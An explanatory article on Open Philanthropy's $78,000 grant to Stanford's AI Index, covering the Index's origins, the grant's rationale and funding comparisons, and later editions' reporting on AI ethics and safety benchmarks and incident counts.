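# Open Philanthropy's support for the Stanford AI Index report

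## How the AI Index began and who paid for it, 2016 to early 2021

In September 2021 Open Philanthropy, a large American funder of work on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI), recommended a $78,000 grant to Stanford University to support the AI Index. The public grant page, *Stanford University — AI Index*, is the only known record of Open Philanthropy funding the Index directly.

The AI Index is a yearly report from a team at Stanford. It gathers figures on AI research papers, investment, policy and public opinion, and on how AI systems score on standard tests. The first edition came out in November 2017, almost four years before Open Philanthropy's grant. Other funders, mostly technology and consulting companies, paid for the project in those years.

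Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and it became an independent organisation in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). It recommends grants to funding partners, chiefly Good Ventures, which pay for them. On 18 November 2025, four years after the grant to the Index, it renamed itself Coefficient Giving. In announcing the change, Coefficient Giving (2025) dated its first support for AI safety to 2015 and said it had helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away over $4 billion across all causes.

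### A yearly companion to a hundred-year study

The Index grew out of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a Stanford programme that Eric and Mary Horvitz endowed. In 2008 Eric Horvitz, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, commissioned a panel on the long-term future of AI. According to AI100, the panel's questions proved too large for one study, so Horvitz proposed a programme that would revisit them for a century, and Stanford accepted it in 2014. About every five years, AI100's standing committee recruits a panel of experts to reassess the field and its effects on people's lives.

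The organisers had expected to prepare for several years, but within months they found that AI was entering daily life too quickly for that timetable, according to *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence* (Grosz and Stone, 2018). Barbara Grosz chaired the standing committee and Peter Stone chaired the first panel. That panel, which had 17 members, hurried out a report in September 2016 on how AI might change life in North American cities by 2030. The panel relied on expert judgement, reviewing the past fifteen years and projecting the next fifteen for each of eight areas, such as transport and healthcare. The next report was about five years away, and AI100 had no regular way of tracking AI's progress in the meantime.

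Yoav Shoham, an emeritus professor of computer science at Stanford, proposed collecting data on AI because he thought people had plenty of opinions about it but little shared data. At the launch, he said that "we are flying blind in our discussions about artificial Intelligence". *Towards the AI Index* (Shoham, 2017) listed the questions people were asking: which areas were progressing and how fast, whether AI would raise productivity and lengthen lives, and whether it would destroy jobs, entrench biases or concentrate wealth. Shoham accepted that people would disagree on these questions, since the field had more unknowns than knowns, but he wanted them to start from the same facts. He noted that even AI researchers could barely keep track of their own field, and that it was harder still for outsiders.

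The launch announcement, Stanford News' *Stanford-led artificial intelligence index tracks emerging field* (2017), compared the new index to gross domestic product and the S&P 500. The comparison is a little generous. GDP is a single number with an agreed definition, measured in money, whereas the first AI Index was closer to a dashboard, with at least 18 measures and no common unit.

Shoham assembled a steering committee of Ray Perrault from the research institute SRI International, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Jack Clark from OpenAI. The committee hired Calvin LeGassick as project manager. Russ Altman, the faculty director of AI100, said that AI100 had been "very happy to seed" the Index. Stanford News named the funders as AI100, Google, Microsoft and Toutiao, a Chinese news app. *The 2017 AI Index Report* (2017), a page from Stanford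 HAI, the institute that later hosted the Index, lists the sponsors as Google, Microsoft and ByteDance, Toutiao's parent company, and neither list includes Open Philanthropy.

### What the 2017 edition measured

The team sorted its figures into measures of the field's "volume of activity", measures of the systems' "technical performance", and "derivative measures", which related one trend to another.

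Enrolment is a typical volume measure. The number of students taking Stanford's introductory machine learning course had grown 45-fold in thirty years, while the number of AI papers published annually had grown ninefold in twenty. Much of the difference comes from the longer span, since these figures are equivalent to steady growth of about 13.5 per cent a year for enrolment and about 11.6 per cent for papers. Such figures measure people's interest in AI, which would rise with a fashion as well as with a breakthrough.

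To measure technical performance, which enrolment figures could not show, the team used benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so researchers can compare one system with another. One example is ImageNet, a yearly contest in which programs identify the objects in photographs. *Measuring the Progress of AI Research*, a public notebook of benchmark results by Eckersley and Nasser, gives winning error rates of 28.2 per cent in 2010, 16.4 per cent in 2012, 3.6 per cent in 2015 and 2.3 per cent in 2017. The error rate fell by a factor of about twelve in seven years, or by some 30 per cent a year on average. But the score covers only one task under contest conditions, and it doesn't show whether the same program could identify objects in blurred security camera footage.

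A derivative measure can be as simple as a division. Since 2000, the number of active AI startups had grown 14-fold, while venture capital investment in them had grown sixfold. As an illustration, dividing six by fourteen gives about 0.43, so on these figures venture investment per startup had fallen by more than half even though both totals had grown. The team's own attempt at a derivative measure was the AI Vibrancy Index, which combined trends from universities and industry into one score for the liveliness of the field. Stanford HAI rightly describes it as exploratory, because the score depends on how much weight each trend gets, and there is no obvious way to decide whether a doubling of papers should count as much as a doubling of investment.

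The edition also had a section on tasks where machines were nearing or passing human performance, with a discussion of why such comparisons are hard to make, and a forum in which experts commented on the data. Shoham acknowledged that the report was still very centred on the United States, needed a greater diversity of voices, and counted only venture capital as investment, leaving out spending by governments and established companies. The last omission is serious, because a sixfold rise in venture capital does not include the money that Google or Microsoft put into their own laboratories.

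### The money that went to the Electronic Frontier Foundation

The ImageNet notebook is also the earliest link between Open Philanthropy's money and the Index. Peter Eckersley and Yomna Nasser, who wrote it, worked at the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group.

In May 2016 Holden Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's executive director, and Helen Toner, a research analyst there, talked to Eckersley and his colleague Jeremy Gillula to find out how a funder could support policy work on the long-term outcomes of AI. Open Philanthropy's notes, *A conversation with Dr. Peter Eckersley and Dr. Jeremy Gillula* (2016), deal mostly with international governance, the danger of an arms race and how to stop spies from stealing AI programs. Nobody proposed an index of progress, but Gillula said that AI would probably advance through a gradual stream of software releases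 and that important technical developments would likely have a lead period of one to two years. Such a short warning would help only people who were watching closely, though the notes don't make that point.

Six months later, in November 2016, Open Philanthropy recommended $199,000 to EFF, more than two and a half times what it would later recommend for the Index. Open Philanthropy's *Electronic Frontier Foundation — Artificial Intelligence Scenarios and Social Impacts* (2016) describes the purpose broadly, as preliminary work led by Eckersley on policy questions related to progress in AI, and cites his background in technology policy as the reason for the grant. *Electronic Frontier Foundation — AI Scenarios and Social Impacts*, from Good Ventures, which paid the grant, also records it.

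The notebook followed in June 2017. Eckersley, in *EFF Launches New AI Progress Measurement Project*, presented it as an attempt to find the ratio of hype to real progress. It is organised into "problems", each an ability to learn some kind of task, such as recognising images. Large problems break down into smaller ones. A problem can have one or more "metrics", usually tied to a test dataset, and each metric has "measurements", the scores that particular programs achieved on particular dates. The authors also listed problems that had no metric, so that other researchers could see where a test was missing.

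Eckersley and Nasser state that Open Philanthropy (then the Open Philanthropy Project) supported EFF's work on the notebook, and they thank Toner, among others, for conversations and suggestions. They do not name a grant, but it is a safe inference that the support was the $199,000 grant, which was for work by the same man on the same subject and came seven months before the notebook.

The link between the notebook and the Index is less certain. Stanford News listed EFF among fourteen suppliers of data for the 2017 edition, alongside the publisher Elsevier, the job site Indeed and two teams at Google, but did not specify what each supplied. EFF probably supplied data from the notebook. If so, Open Philanthropy's money helped to produce some of the benchmark data in the first AI Index. It would still be an overstatement to say that the EFF grant funded the Index, because it came a year before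 the Index was launched and nothing in its stated purpose suggests a connection to Stanford.

### Early doubts

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington who had recently drawn up a roadmap of AI policy issues, was unsure about the value of measuring AI progress. "I'm not sure how useful it'll be," he said. Stanford CIS's *Do We Need a Speedometer for Artificial Intelligence?* reports his view that decision-makers need a high-level grasp of the technology and a strong sense of values more than they need granular scores.

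Shoham and his colleagues do not seem to have answered Calo directly. EFF made the opposite case in the post that launched the notebook. It argued that badly designed machine learning can violate privacy, threaten safety and entrench injustice, and that lawmakers and journalists must foresee such problems instead of catching up with them afterwards, which requires knowing the state of the field.

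Calo seems to me right about privacy, the example here, because an error rate on ImageNet doesn't help decide who may film whom. The same is true of most questions about what people should be allowed to do with a tool that works. His argument is weaker on timing, because a high-level grasp of a technology includes a rough idea of what it can currently do, and that changes. A legislator who had learnt about image recognition in 2011, when the winning program got about a quarter of the ImageNet test wrong, would have been badly out of date by 2015.

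Michael Wooldridge, a computer scientist at Oxford, raised the separate problem that there was no way to measure progress towards general AI, meaning a system with the breadth of human intelligence. The Index's founders hardly disputed this. Shoham told Stanford News that computers still lacked the common sense and general intelligence of a five-year-old, though this was a judgement rather than a measurement. Grosz and Stone, writing in 2018, went further and called a general-purpose AI capability science fiction. Eckersley and Nasser had made a small start by tagging problems as solvable by most capable humans, solvable only by the very best humans or human organisations, or not yet solvable by anyone. These tags sort tasks by difficulty but don't show how many solved tasks would add up to general intelligence.

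### The move to Stanford HAI and the 2019 workshop

*The AI Index 2018 Annual Report* (Shoham, Perrault and colleagues, 2018) was published under a new host, Stanford's Human-Centered AI Initiative, the forerunner of the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (Stanford HAI). The steering committee had grown to nine members, among them Grosz, James Manyika of the McKinsey Global Institute and Terah Lyons of the Partnership on AI. The 2019 edition tracked three times as many datasets as the 2018 edition.

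Even with more data, it was still unclear how to interpret it. On 30 October 2019 the team brought over 150 experts to Stanford HAI for a workshop on that question. *Measurement in AI Policy* (Mishra, Clark and Perrault, 2020) identifies six problems from the workshop's more than 40 presentations.

The most basic question was how to define AI. Susan Woodward of Sand Hill Econometrics, a firm that had supplied data for the 2017 edition, asked whether an "AI company" is one that makes AI tools, one that uses them, or both. Any count of AI startups depends on the answer, and so does the 14-fold rise reported in the 2017 edition.

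Another problem was how to measure technical progress. Researchers can tune a system to one dataset and so overstate what it can do, and they abandon easy benchmarks for harder ones, which breaks the long series that an index needs. In the EFF notebook, for example, the best score on CIFAR-10, a test of image recognition, rose from 80.0 per cent in July 2011 to 96.5 per cent in February 2015, and none of the later entries, which run to July 2017, beats it. The error on ImageNet was still falling, so anyone watching CIFAR-10 alone would have wrongly thought that image recognition had stalled. Christopher Potts also warned that comparisons with people often underestimate human performance, and that systems with high scores on narrow tasks often fail when someone alters the examples slightly.

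Publication data raised a third set of questions. Counts of papers can show which countries and institutions contribute to AI, but they are subject to the same problems with definitions. The workshop also found no settled method for inferring authors' gender or location from their names.

The economic effects were even harder to measure. Inputs such as software, skills and data are often intangible, and many of the outputs are services, so neither has a clear price. Daniel Rock of MIT noted that AI costs a lot to build and little to run, so investment figures may not reflect its value. Brynjolfsson stressed that productivity gains lag behind adoption because organisations take a long time to change how they work. Some researchers used job advertisements to estimate adoption, which is quicker and cheaper than a survey.

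Many measures had been proposed for AI's wider effects on society. Mishra and colleagues cite 169 metrics for tracking human rights and the United Nations' development goals. The structured data needed for these metrics was missing, as was basic knowledge of where anyone was using AI for such purposes.

The workshop raised mainly questions about the remaining problem of how to measure the risks and threats of AI systems already in use. The worries ranged from fake news and deepfake videos to surveillance and autonomous weapons, and none had an agreed unit of measurement. Several speakers recommended extensive testing and more than one metric for the safety of automated systems. Dorsa Sadigh and Matthew Kenney observed that research on ethics rarely reached the main proceedings of AI conferences and ended up in small workshops instead, so even a count of papers would have missed much of it.

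Open Philanthropy was still not listed as a backer. In the workshop paper, Mishra and colleagues thank McKinsey, Google, OpenAI, Genpact, AI21 Labs and PricewaterhouseCoopers as sponsors of the Index. At least two of these sponsors, McKinsey and OpenAI, also had people on the 2018 steering committee.

For the 2021 edition the team expanded the data again and worked with a broader set of outside organisations to check it. One finding was that AI ethics lacked benchmarks.

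## The September 2021 grant and the reasons for it

Open Philanthropy publicly explained the $78,000 grant in two sentences. It placed the grant within "Potential Risks from Advanced AI", its focus area for work on AI risk. The only reason it gave was that some of the Index's data is "relevant to AI safety and AI ethics", and it did not explain why such data merited funding.

Open Philanthropy does not name the grant investigator, the staff member who examined the proposal. It also does not say how long the money was meant to last, what Stanford would spend it on, what would count as success, or whether anyone reviewed the results. The missing purpose matters most, because the case for the grant is much stronger if the money paid for something specific, such as a survey or part of a researcher's salary, than if it went into the general budget.

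Open Philanthropy sometimes published more about a grant than it did for the Index, even when the sum was small. For a $50,000 grant in 2020 to AI Impacts, a group that studies strategic questions about advanced AI, it named Tom Davidson and Ajeya Cotra as investigators. One month before the Index grant, it named Catherine Olsson as the investigator of a $330,792 grant to Stanford, according to Longterm Wiki's *Stanford University — Adversarial Robustness Research (Shibani Santurkar)*, a copy of the grant record. Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — MineRL BASALT Competition* reproduces the description of a $70,000 grant from July 2021 for a contest in training AI systems inside the video game Minecraft. That description also has no named investigator, but unlike the one for the Index, it explains the grant's purpose, which was to spur interest in AI systems that learn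 from human feedback.

### The date and the programme

Open Philanthropy made the grant in September 2021. Some descriptions call it forecasting grantmaking and wrongly date it to about 2017. Open Philanthropy's grants database has an entry for the Index with the same amount and focus area as the grant page, and searches turn up no second one. Open Philanthropy later gave $120,000 for a Stanford workshop on the economic effects of advanced AI, but that money was not for the Index. It notes that one of the workshop's organisers was a lab at Stanford HAI led by Erik Brynjolfsson, a member of the Index's first steering committee.

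Another check is *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far*, a December 2020 post by Luke Muehlhauser. He led Open Philanthropy's work on AI governance, meaning the laws, norms and institutions that affect how AI turns out. A footnote lists every grant that Open Philanthropy had made at least partly for its effect on governance. Its 37 entries, from 2015 to 2020, include the EFF grant and two grants to AI Impacts, but no grant for the Index. The list would omit a grant made for purely technical reasons, though a general report on AI would be an unusual thing to fund for such reasons.

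The mistaken date may come from the Index's first edition, which appeared in 2017. Longterm Wiki's *Stanford University — AI Alignment Research (2021)* records that Open Philanthropy supported research at Stanford that year, but that the money went to the computer scientist Percy Liang.

Open Philanthropy did not file the grant under forecasting, though that label is less wrong in substance. Forecasting became an official focus area only in early 2024, as *New Grantmaking Program* (Tereick, 2024) announced. Before that, Muehlhauser's AI governance team handled forecasting grants, so Open Philanthropy had no separate official area for the Index grant in September 2021. It kept the grant under AI risk after adding Forecasting to its website menu.

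Even then, Open Philanthropy filed several grants for forecasting AI under AI risk, including $39,000 for Yan Zhang's research on AI forecasting and governance at San José State University and $1,071,000 for a panel of experts to forecast AI's capabilities and economic effects. The AI risk heading therefore doesn't rule out an interest in measurement or prediction. Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting* defines forecasting as putting probabilities on future events and later scoring them. The Index doesn't fit that definition because it mostly records what has already happened, though a forecaster could use it as raw material.

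### The case for the grant

Open Philanthropy has not published its argument for the grant. Its general thinking about AI is public, but readers can only infer how it applies to the Index.

Muehlhauser's post is the best guide to the reasons for the grant, because he wrote it only nine months earlier. He explained that Open Philanthropy was concerned above all with "transformative AI", which he defined as software that affects the world's course at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. Such software would not need the breadth of human intelligence. In his deliberately extreme example, narrow programs that automated parts of nuclear command could have that much effect by causing a war. Open Philanthropy also thought that transformative AI might arrive fairly soon. Berger and Oehlsen recall in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* that in 2016 the organisation put the chance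 that it would arrive by 2036 at 10 per cent or more.

Muehlhauser wrote that tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce the danger, or it might give an advantage to countries with lower safety standards. He called this "sign uncertainty" and illustrated its effect with a hypothetical $1 million grant that has a 40 per cent chance of producing 100 units of benefit and otherwise does nothing. Its expected value is 0.4 × 100 = 40 units, so each unit costs $25,000. If there is also a 20 per cent chance of 100 units of harm, the expected value falls to 40 − 20 = 20 units, and each unit costs $50,000.

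A funder in this position has good reason to pay for information. Muehlhauser's priorities included research on how AI may develop over time and better-informed advice for governments, and the Index could plausibly contribute to both. If officials can see that AI systems went from failing a test to passing it within two years, they have some warning that rules written for the older systems may not fit. Publishing facts is also less likely than campaigning for a particular law to push policy in the wrong direction, though figures on which country leads in AI, for example, might encourage governments to race.

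Muehlhauser did not mention the Index, but he listed related work that he had found helpful, including data-driven analyses of semiconductor supply chains and the AI workforce, and the newsletter *Import AI* by Jack Clark, who was on the Index's steering committee. He added that a grantee need not have "any interest in transformative AI", so long as its work had a decent chance of improving how transformative AI turned out, which meant that the Index's broad remit did not rule it out.

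He also opened the post with a report that changed policy. As the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, with more than 27,000 nuclear weapons on its territory, two foundations paid for a task force on preventing their spread. Its report, by Ash Carter and others, deeply impressed Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, who introduced a bill to help secure and dismantle the arsenal. By 2013 the resulting programme had eliminated more than 7,600 warheads. Someone with this story in mind might like the idea of a small grant to a report that officials read. The Index has a less direct link to policy, however, because its team publishes general data for anyone to use, while Carter briefed the senators in person and helped to draft the bill.

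Open Philanthropy later made the case for measurement more directly. In a 2025 essay, Berger and Oehlsen named "visibility" into AI's capabilities as one of three pillars of its AI strategy, and warned that without it rapid advances could blindside society. Their main example was testing the most advanced models for dangerous abilities, but they also valued public understanding of where AI was heading. Because the essay came four years after the grant, it is weak evidence of the reasons for it.

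### Doubts about the grant

Most of the Index's data has little to do with catastrophic risk. Course enrolments and counts of startups, for example, don't show whether an AI system might help someone build a weapon. The best argument for the Index's relevance is that the danger depends partly on how fast AI improves, and benchmark scores and investment are at least rough evidence of that. This seems a fair defence of some of the data, though it hardly applies to enrolments. Open Philanthropy may also have wanted to strengthen the thin coverage of safety and ethics, since it singled out those subjects in its description.

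It is also unclear whether the Index needed the grant, since companies were already funding it and Stanford had published four editions without a known grant from Open Philanthropy. The grant could still have made the Index more independent, because several sponsors sold or built the technology it measured, and a funder worried about AI risk would have different interests. Company money also does not seem to have met every need, since Stanford HAI has described itself as reliant on philanthropy and invited gifts that could support the Index. But $78,000 could have reduced the reliance on companies only slightly. Neither Stanford nor Open Philanthropy appears to have published the Index's budget for that year, so outsiders cannot calculate the grant's share of it.

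The hardest objection to answer is that the money may have changed nothing. If Stanford would have published the same report anyway, the grant only freed $78,000 for some other use. The commitment to "hits-based giving" in Muehlhauser's post, which means accepting many failures for the sake of a few large successes, suggests a reply. At the $25,000 per unit in his first example, a $78,000 grant has to produce 3.12 units on average, which a 3.12 per cent chance of a 100-unit success would achieve.

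This test is harder to meet than it sounds, because good that the Index would have done without Open Philanthropy's grant doesn't count. If the $78,000 paid for a safety chapter or a survey that Stanford would otherwise have dropped, a chance of a few per cent might be defensible. If the money went into the general budget, the chance was probably much lower. Open Philanthropy did not state on its grant page how Stanford spent the money.

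### How the sum compares with other grants

Two months after the Index grant, Open Philanthropy recommended $1.5 million over three years to Liang's group at Stanford. Longterm Wiki lists the purpose as research on AI safety and alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) and training younger researchers. This grant was meant to make AI safer directly and was 19 times the size of the Index grant.

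The later benchmark grants are a closer comparison, because they too paid for measurement. Good Ventures' *Stanford University — LLM Cybersecurity Benchmark* records $2,937,000 in July 2024 for another of Liang's projects, a test of how well agents (systems that use a large language model to carry out tasks) can conduct cyberattacks. Open Philanthropy recommended $880,000 over two years for Tatsunori Hashimoto's large experiment at Stanford on whether such agents can come up with ideas for machine learning research. Longterm Wiki's *Princeton University — AI R&D Benchmark* lists $863,143 for Arvind Narayanan's test of how well AI can do AI research and development. The cybersecurity and Princeton grants both came through a call for proposals to test agents on "consequential real-world tasks", so by then the funder was asking for particular kinds of measurement.

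Epoch AI, which studies trends in machine learning, is probably the nearest equivalent to the Index among the larger grantees. Open Philanthropy's *Epoch — General Support (2022)* records a first grant of $1,960,000, nine months after the grant to the Index. Open Philanthropy gave another $6,922,565 in April 2023, and Good Ventures' *Epoch AI — General Support (2025)* adds $4,132,488 over two years. Open Philanthropy also recommended $188,558 for Epoch's "worldview investigations", which brings the total to about $13.2 million, or 169 times the Index grant.

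AI Impacts received much less. Open Philanthropy lists six grants to it totaling $1,511,893, from $32,000 in 2016 to $620,000 in 2023. One paid for a survey of experts, according to Good Ventures' *AI Impacts — Expert Survey on Progress in AI*.

| Grant | Amount | Multiple of the Index grant |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, general support (2020) | $50,000 | 0.6 |
| **Stanford, AI Index (September 2021)** | **$78,000** | **1.0** |
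| AI Impacts, expert survey (August 2023) | $345,000 | 4.4 |
| Princeton, AI research benchmark | $863,143 | 11.1 |
| Stanford, research-ideas benchmark | $880,000 | 11.3 |
| Stanford, Liang's alignment research (November 2021) | $1,500,000 | 19.2 |
| Epoch AI, general support (June 2022) | $1,960,000 | 25.1 |
| Stanford, cybersecurity benchmark (July 2024) | $2,937,000 | 37.7 |
| Epoch AI, general support (February 2025) | $4,132,488 | 53.0 |
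| Epoch AI, general support (April 2023) | $6,922,565 | 88.8 |

These ratios exaggerate the difference somewhat. Liang's alignment grant was for three years, or $500,000 a year. If the Index grant covered one year, which is only a guess, the annual ratio would be 6.4 rather than 19.2. Most of the larger grants also came after 2021, when AI had advanced considerably and Open Philanthropy saw more opportunities to fund work on its risks.

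Building a benchmark to produce new figures also costs more per figure than gathering existing ones. Researchers have to devise tasks, run AI systems on them and check that the scoring is sound. One addition to such a project can cost more than the whole Index grant. Longterm Wiki records $250,000 for an extra engineer on Holistic Evaluation of Language Models, a Stanford project that tests language models for capability, safety and fairness. The Index team mostly gathered figures that others had produced, which can reach people who would never read a technical paper. But the team couldn't report results from tests that nobody had run. When the 2021 edition found few benchmarks for AI ethics, the team could point out the gap, but filling it would take a more expensive grant to build new benchmarks.

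### The lack of an evaluation

Neither Open Philanthropy nor anyone else appears to have published an evaluation of the Index grant, though Open Philanthropy may have assessed it privately. Open Philanthropy has said that its staff make probability forecasts about grants, such as 70 per cent confidence that a grantee will reach a certain milestone within a year, and check them later. No such forecast for the Index has been published.

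Renewals are a rough substitute for a published review, since funders often pay again when they like the results. Open Philanthropy renewed its support for both Epoch and AI Impacts several times, but there is no known second grant to the Index. Open Philanthropy may have been disappointed, but it is just as possible that Stanford never asked for more money or that the $78,000 was for a single piece of work.

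## The AI Index after the grant, 2022 to 2026

In March 2022, six months after the grant, Stanford HAI published an edition of the AI Index with a new chapter on technical AI ethics. No known source shows that the $78,000 grant paid for the chapter, although Open Philanthropy had singled out data on safety and ethics. The chapter's acknowledgements list researchers in AI ethics and no funder. The team also had its own reason to write the chapter, because it had found in the 2021 edition that AI ethics lacked benchmarks.

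The subject has had its own chapter ever since. The team called the chapter "Technical AI Ethics" in 2022 and 2023 and "Responsible AI" from 2024. It originally covered bias and offensive language, and the team gradually added more on misuse.

### Toxic language and bias

Helen Ngo of the AI company Cohere and Ellie Sakhaee of Microsoft wrote the 2022 chapter, *Technical AI Ethics* (Ngo and Sakhaee, 2022). They distinguished benchmarks from "diagnostic metrics", which measure how well a system works for particular groups of people. The benchmark StereoSet, for example, checks how often a language model (a program that learns from large amounts of text to produce more) prefers a stereotype to an alternative, but not whether a product built on the model works worse for some users. A diagnostic metric could show that, but companies often run such tests without publishing the results.

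The chapter's main measure was toxicity. Researchers give a model the opening words of a text from a collection called RealToxicityPrompts and have it write several continuations. Perspective API, a tool from Google's Jigsaw, then estimates how likely each continuation is to be toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful enough to drive someone out of a conversation. They report the average of the worst scores and how often to expect a toxic continuation. On this kind of test, a 2021 model with 280 billion parameters (numbers adjusted during training) produced 29 per cent more toxicity than a 2018 model with 117 million. Training data also mattered a great deal. A model trained on a collection of e-books was surprisingly toxic, possibly because the collection contained many explicit romance novels.

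Perspective API produces these scores, so they include any mistakes it makes. The prompts are all in English. The worst of 25 continuations will usually be worse than the worst of five, so two scores are comparable only if the researchers drew the same number. The scores have a larger gap for a funder worried about catastrophe, because polite and accurate instructions for making a poison would count as harmless. The chapter served Open Philanthropy's interest in ethics much better than its interest in safety.

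Ngo and Sakhaee acknowledged that some benchmarks contain wrong labels, that laboratories can game them, and that a test written in 2017 may not suit the way people use AI in 2022. In the next edition, Stanford HAI's *Technical AI Ethics* (2023) reported that language models that did better on certain fairness benchmarks tended to have worse gender bias. Researchers had also found that 11 of 16 datasets for automated fact-checking relied on evidence from fact-checks that did not exist when the claim first appeared. A program could therefore do well on such a dataset and still be useless for checking a new rumour.

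### Extreme risks in the 2024 edition

Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024) came closer than earlier editions to addressing Open Philanthropy's main worry, but it did not measure it. The report stated that "extreme AI risks are difficult to analyze" and described a dispute between people who wanted to concentrate on immediate harms, such as algorithmic discrimination, and people who feared threats to human existence. According to the report, it had become hard to tell which claims had a scientific basis and should inform policy, partly because present harms are tangible while existential threats are theoretical.

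This describes the data fairly, since nobody can measure a catastrophe that has not happened, but it is less helpful to a government that has to prepare for one. Some warning signs are measurable, such as whether a model can break into a computer network, and a yearly report could track them without settling the larger dispute.

The team did original research on how companies report their own tests. The team found that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic mostly tested their models on different responsible AI benchmarks, which made the models' risks hard to compare.

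### Safety tests in 2025 and 2026

Stanford HAI named HELM Safety and AIR-Bench among promising new tools in its summary of the next edition, *The 2025 AI Index Report* (2025). AIR-Bench takes its list of risks from government regulations and company policies, and checks whether a model refuses requests that fall under them. HELM Safety, which comes from another Stanford centre, averages a model's results on five sets of tests, covering social bias, self-harm and abuse, harassment and misinformation, hostile conversations, and the balance between being harmless and being helpful. The last set is useful because otherwise a model could get a high score by refusing everything.

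A year later, HELM Safety was already becoming less able to distinguish between models. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that most models released in 2024 and 2025 scored between 0.90 and 0.98 out of 1. An average can also hide a serious weakness. For example, a model with a perfect score on four sets and 0.50 on the fifth would average (4 × 1.00 + 0.50) / 5 = 0.90, the bottom of that range.

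High scores in ordinary use are also weak evidence that a model can withstand deliberate attack. The 2026 edition covers AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons that grades systems on 12 kinds of hazard, including violent crime and child exploitation. Most models scored "good" or "very good" in ordinary use. When testers tried jailbreaking the models, or talking them out of their safeguards, nearly every score dropped, some by a full grade or more. MLCommons identified the models in the jailbreak test only by number, so readers can't tell which ones did best.

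The 2026 team also repeated its check of which test results companies publish, looking at seven leading models. Nearly all the developers reported scores on standard capability tests, such as mathematics and coding. On nine safety and responsibility benchmarks, most of the 63 possible results had not been published, and only Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had results for more than two benchmarks. The nine include WMDP, which tests for knowledge that could help someone build biological, chemical or cyber weapons, so this comparison is probably the part of the Index closest to Open Philanthropy's stated reasons for worrying about AI.

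An empty cell shows only that a company did not publish a score on that benchmark. The team acknowledged that companies test their models internally and attack them to find weaknesses. A company that published a thorough safety study using its own methods would still have an empty row. The finding is therefore convincing only on the narrower question of whether outsiders can compare models.

The team also searched papers accepted at six AI conferences for keywords and counted 641 on security and safety in 2025, up 23 per cent from 2024. But at the four general conferences, papers on all responsible AI topics made up about 8 per cent of the total. That share has been roughly flat since 2019, so interest in the subject has mostly grown along with the field. The count leaves out unpublished work inside companies, where much of the testing of advanced models takes place.

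### What the incident count measures

The most quoted safety figure in the 2026 edition is the number of recorded AI incidents, which rose 55 per cent, from 233 in 2024 to 362 in 2025. It comes from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI caused harm or nearly did. People submit cases, and editors decide whether AI was involved enough to include them. In one entry from 2025, scammers used fake videos of the Chinese actor Jin Dong to persuade fans that they were in a relationship with him.

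Human review makes the entries more reliable but slows the work. Stanford HAI notes that the database leans towards English-language media and highly visible cases, and that its editors keep adding cases to past years. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) produces a second count, using software to search news in many languages. It found 435 incidents in January 2026, more than the database recorded in all of 2025. The two counts show the same direction of trend, but both depend on what journalists choose to cover.

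Neither count divides incidents by the amount of AI in use, so the rise doesn't show that a typical system became more dangerous. The 2026 edition also reports a survey of businesses by the Index and the consultancy McKinsey, in which the share that had experienced an AI incident was 8 per cent in both 2024 and 2025. Among those businesses, though, the share reporting three to five incidents rose from 30 to 50 per cent. Businesses may not notice or admit every incident, and the survey had no respondents from China. Still, the flat 8 per cent is a reason not to treat the 55 per cent rise as a measure of risk. The database also counts a fraud against one shopper and a failure that endangered thousands as one incident each.

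### Supporting partners since 2022

AI Time Journal's *10 Highlights From The 2022 Artificial Intelligence Index Report* (2022), which covers the first edition after the grant, lists Open Philanthropy as a partner with Google and OpenAI, but the list also includes organisations that supplied data. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report* (2024) provides better evidence for 2024, listing the supporting partners as Google, the National Science Foundation (NSF), Open Philanthropy, OpenAI and the data company Quid.

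The evidence for 2026 is second-hand. Business Data Solutions' *AI Index* (2026), a page on a private wiki, lists the same five and adds Infosys, an Indian technology company. The wiki is not entirely reliable. It links the foundation Schmidt Sciences to the chapter on medicine, but Stanford HAI credits the foundation with helping on the chapter on science. The wiki also uses the name Open Philanthropy, although the organisation had become Coefficient Giving five months before the edition came out. Stanford may have kept an old logo, or the wiki's author may have copied an old list. The 2026 edition plausibly still credited the organisation, but this is unconfirmed.

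The public record shows one grant from Open Philanthropy and does not show whether more money followed. A confirmed credit would not prove that it had paid again, because Stanford may continue to thank past donors. It is also unclear whether every supporting partner gives money, since one of them, Quid, is also listed in the 2024 edition among the organisations that provided data.

### Is the Index independent?

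Stanford HAI describes the Index as independent and argues that this matters because so much AI data comes from organisations with a stake in the technology's success. That is a good reason to have an independent index, but it doesn't establish that this one is independent. Some of the same organisations help run and fund it.

Four of the 18 members of the 2026 steering committee had positions at companies that develop AI: Jack Clark at Anthropic, James Manyika at Google, Juan Carlos Niebles at Salesforce and Yoav Shoham at AI21 Labs. Clark, who was at OpenAI when he joined the first committee, co-directed the 2022 and 2024 editions while at Anthropic. Google and OpenAI, which were supporting partners in 2024, were among the companies whose safety reporting the team criticised that year.

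The index's criticism of AI developers is the best evidence against crude interference. In 2024, the team named OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as companies whose testing was hard to compare. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026) named the same three among the developers that no longer disclosed basic facts, such as the amount of training data, about some of their largest systems. The leadership has also changed. Yolanda Gil of the University of Southern California and Raymond Perrault of SRI International chaired the 2026 committee, and neither lists a post at an AI developer.

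Readers can check some of the work because Stanford HAI publishes the raw data and charts for each edition, names the source under each chart, lists contributors by chapter, and keeps a page of corrections. This makes a false number easier to catch than a biased choice of what to measure. If the committee gave ten pages to investment and one to dangerous capabilities, that emphasis could suit the sponsors even if every figure were accurate. There is no evidence that this has happened. But Stanford does not appear to publish how much each supporting partner gives or how the committee handles conflicts of interest. Either disclosure would make the claim of independence easier to test.

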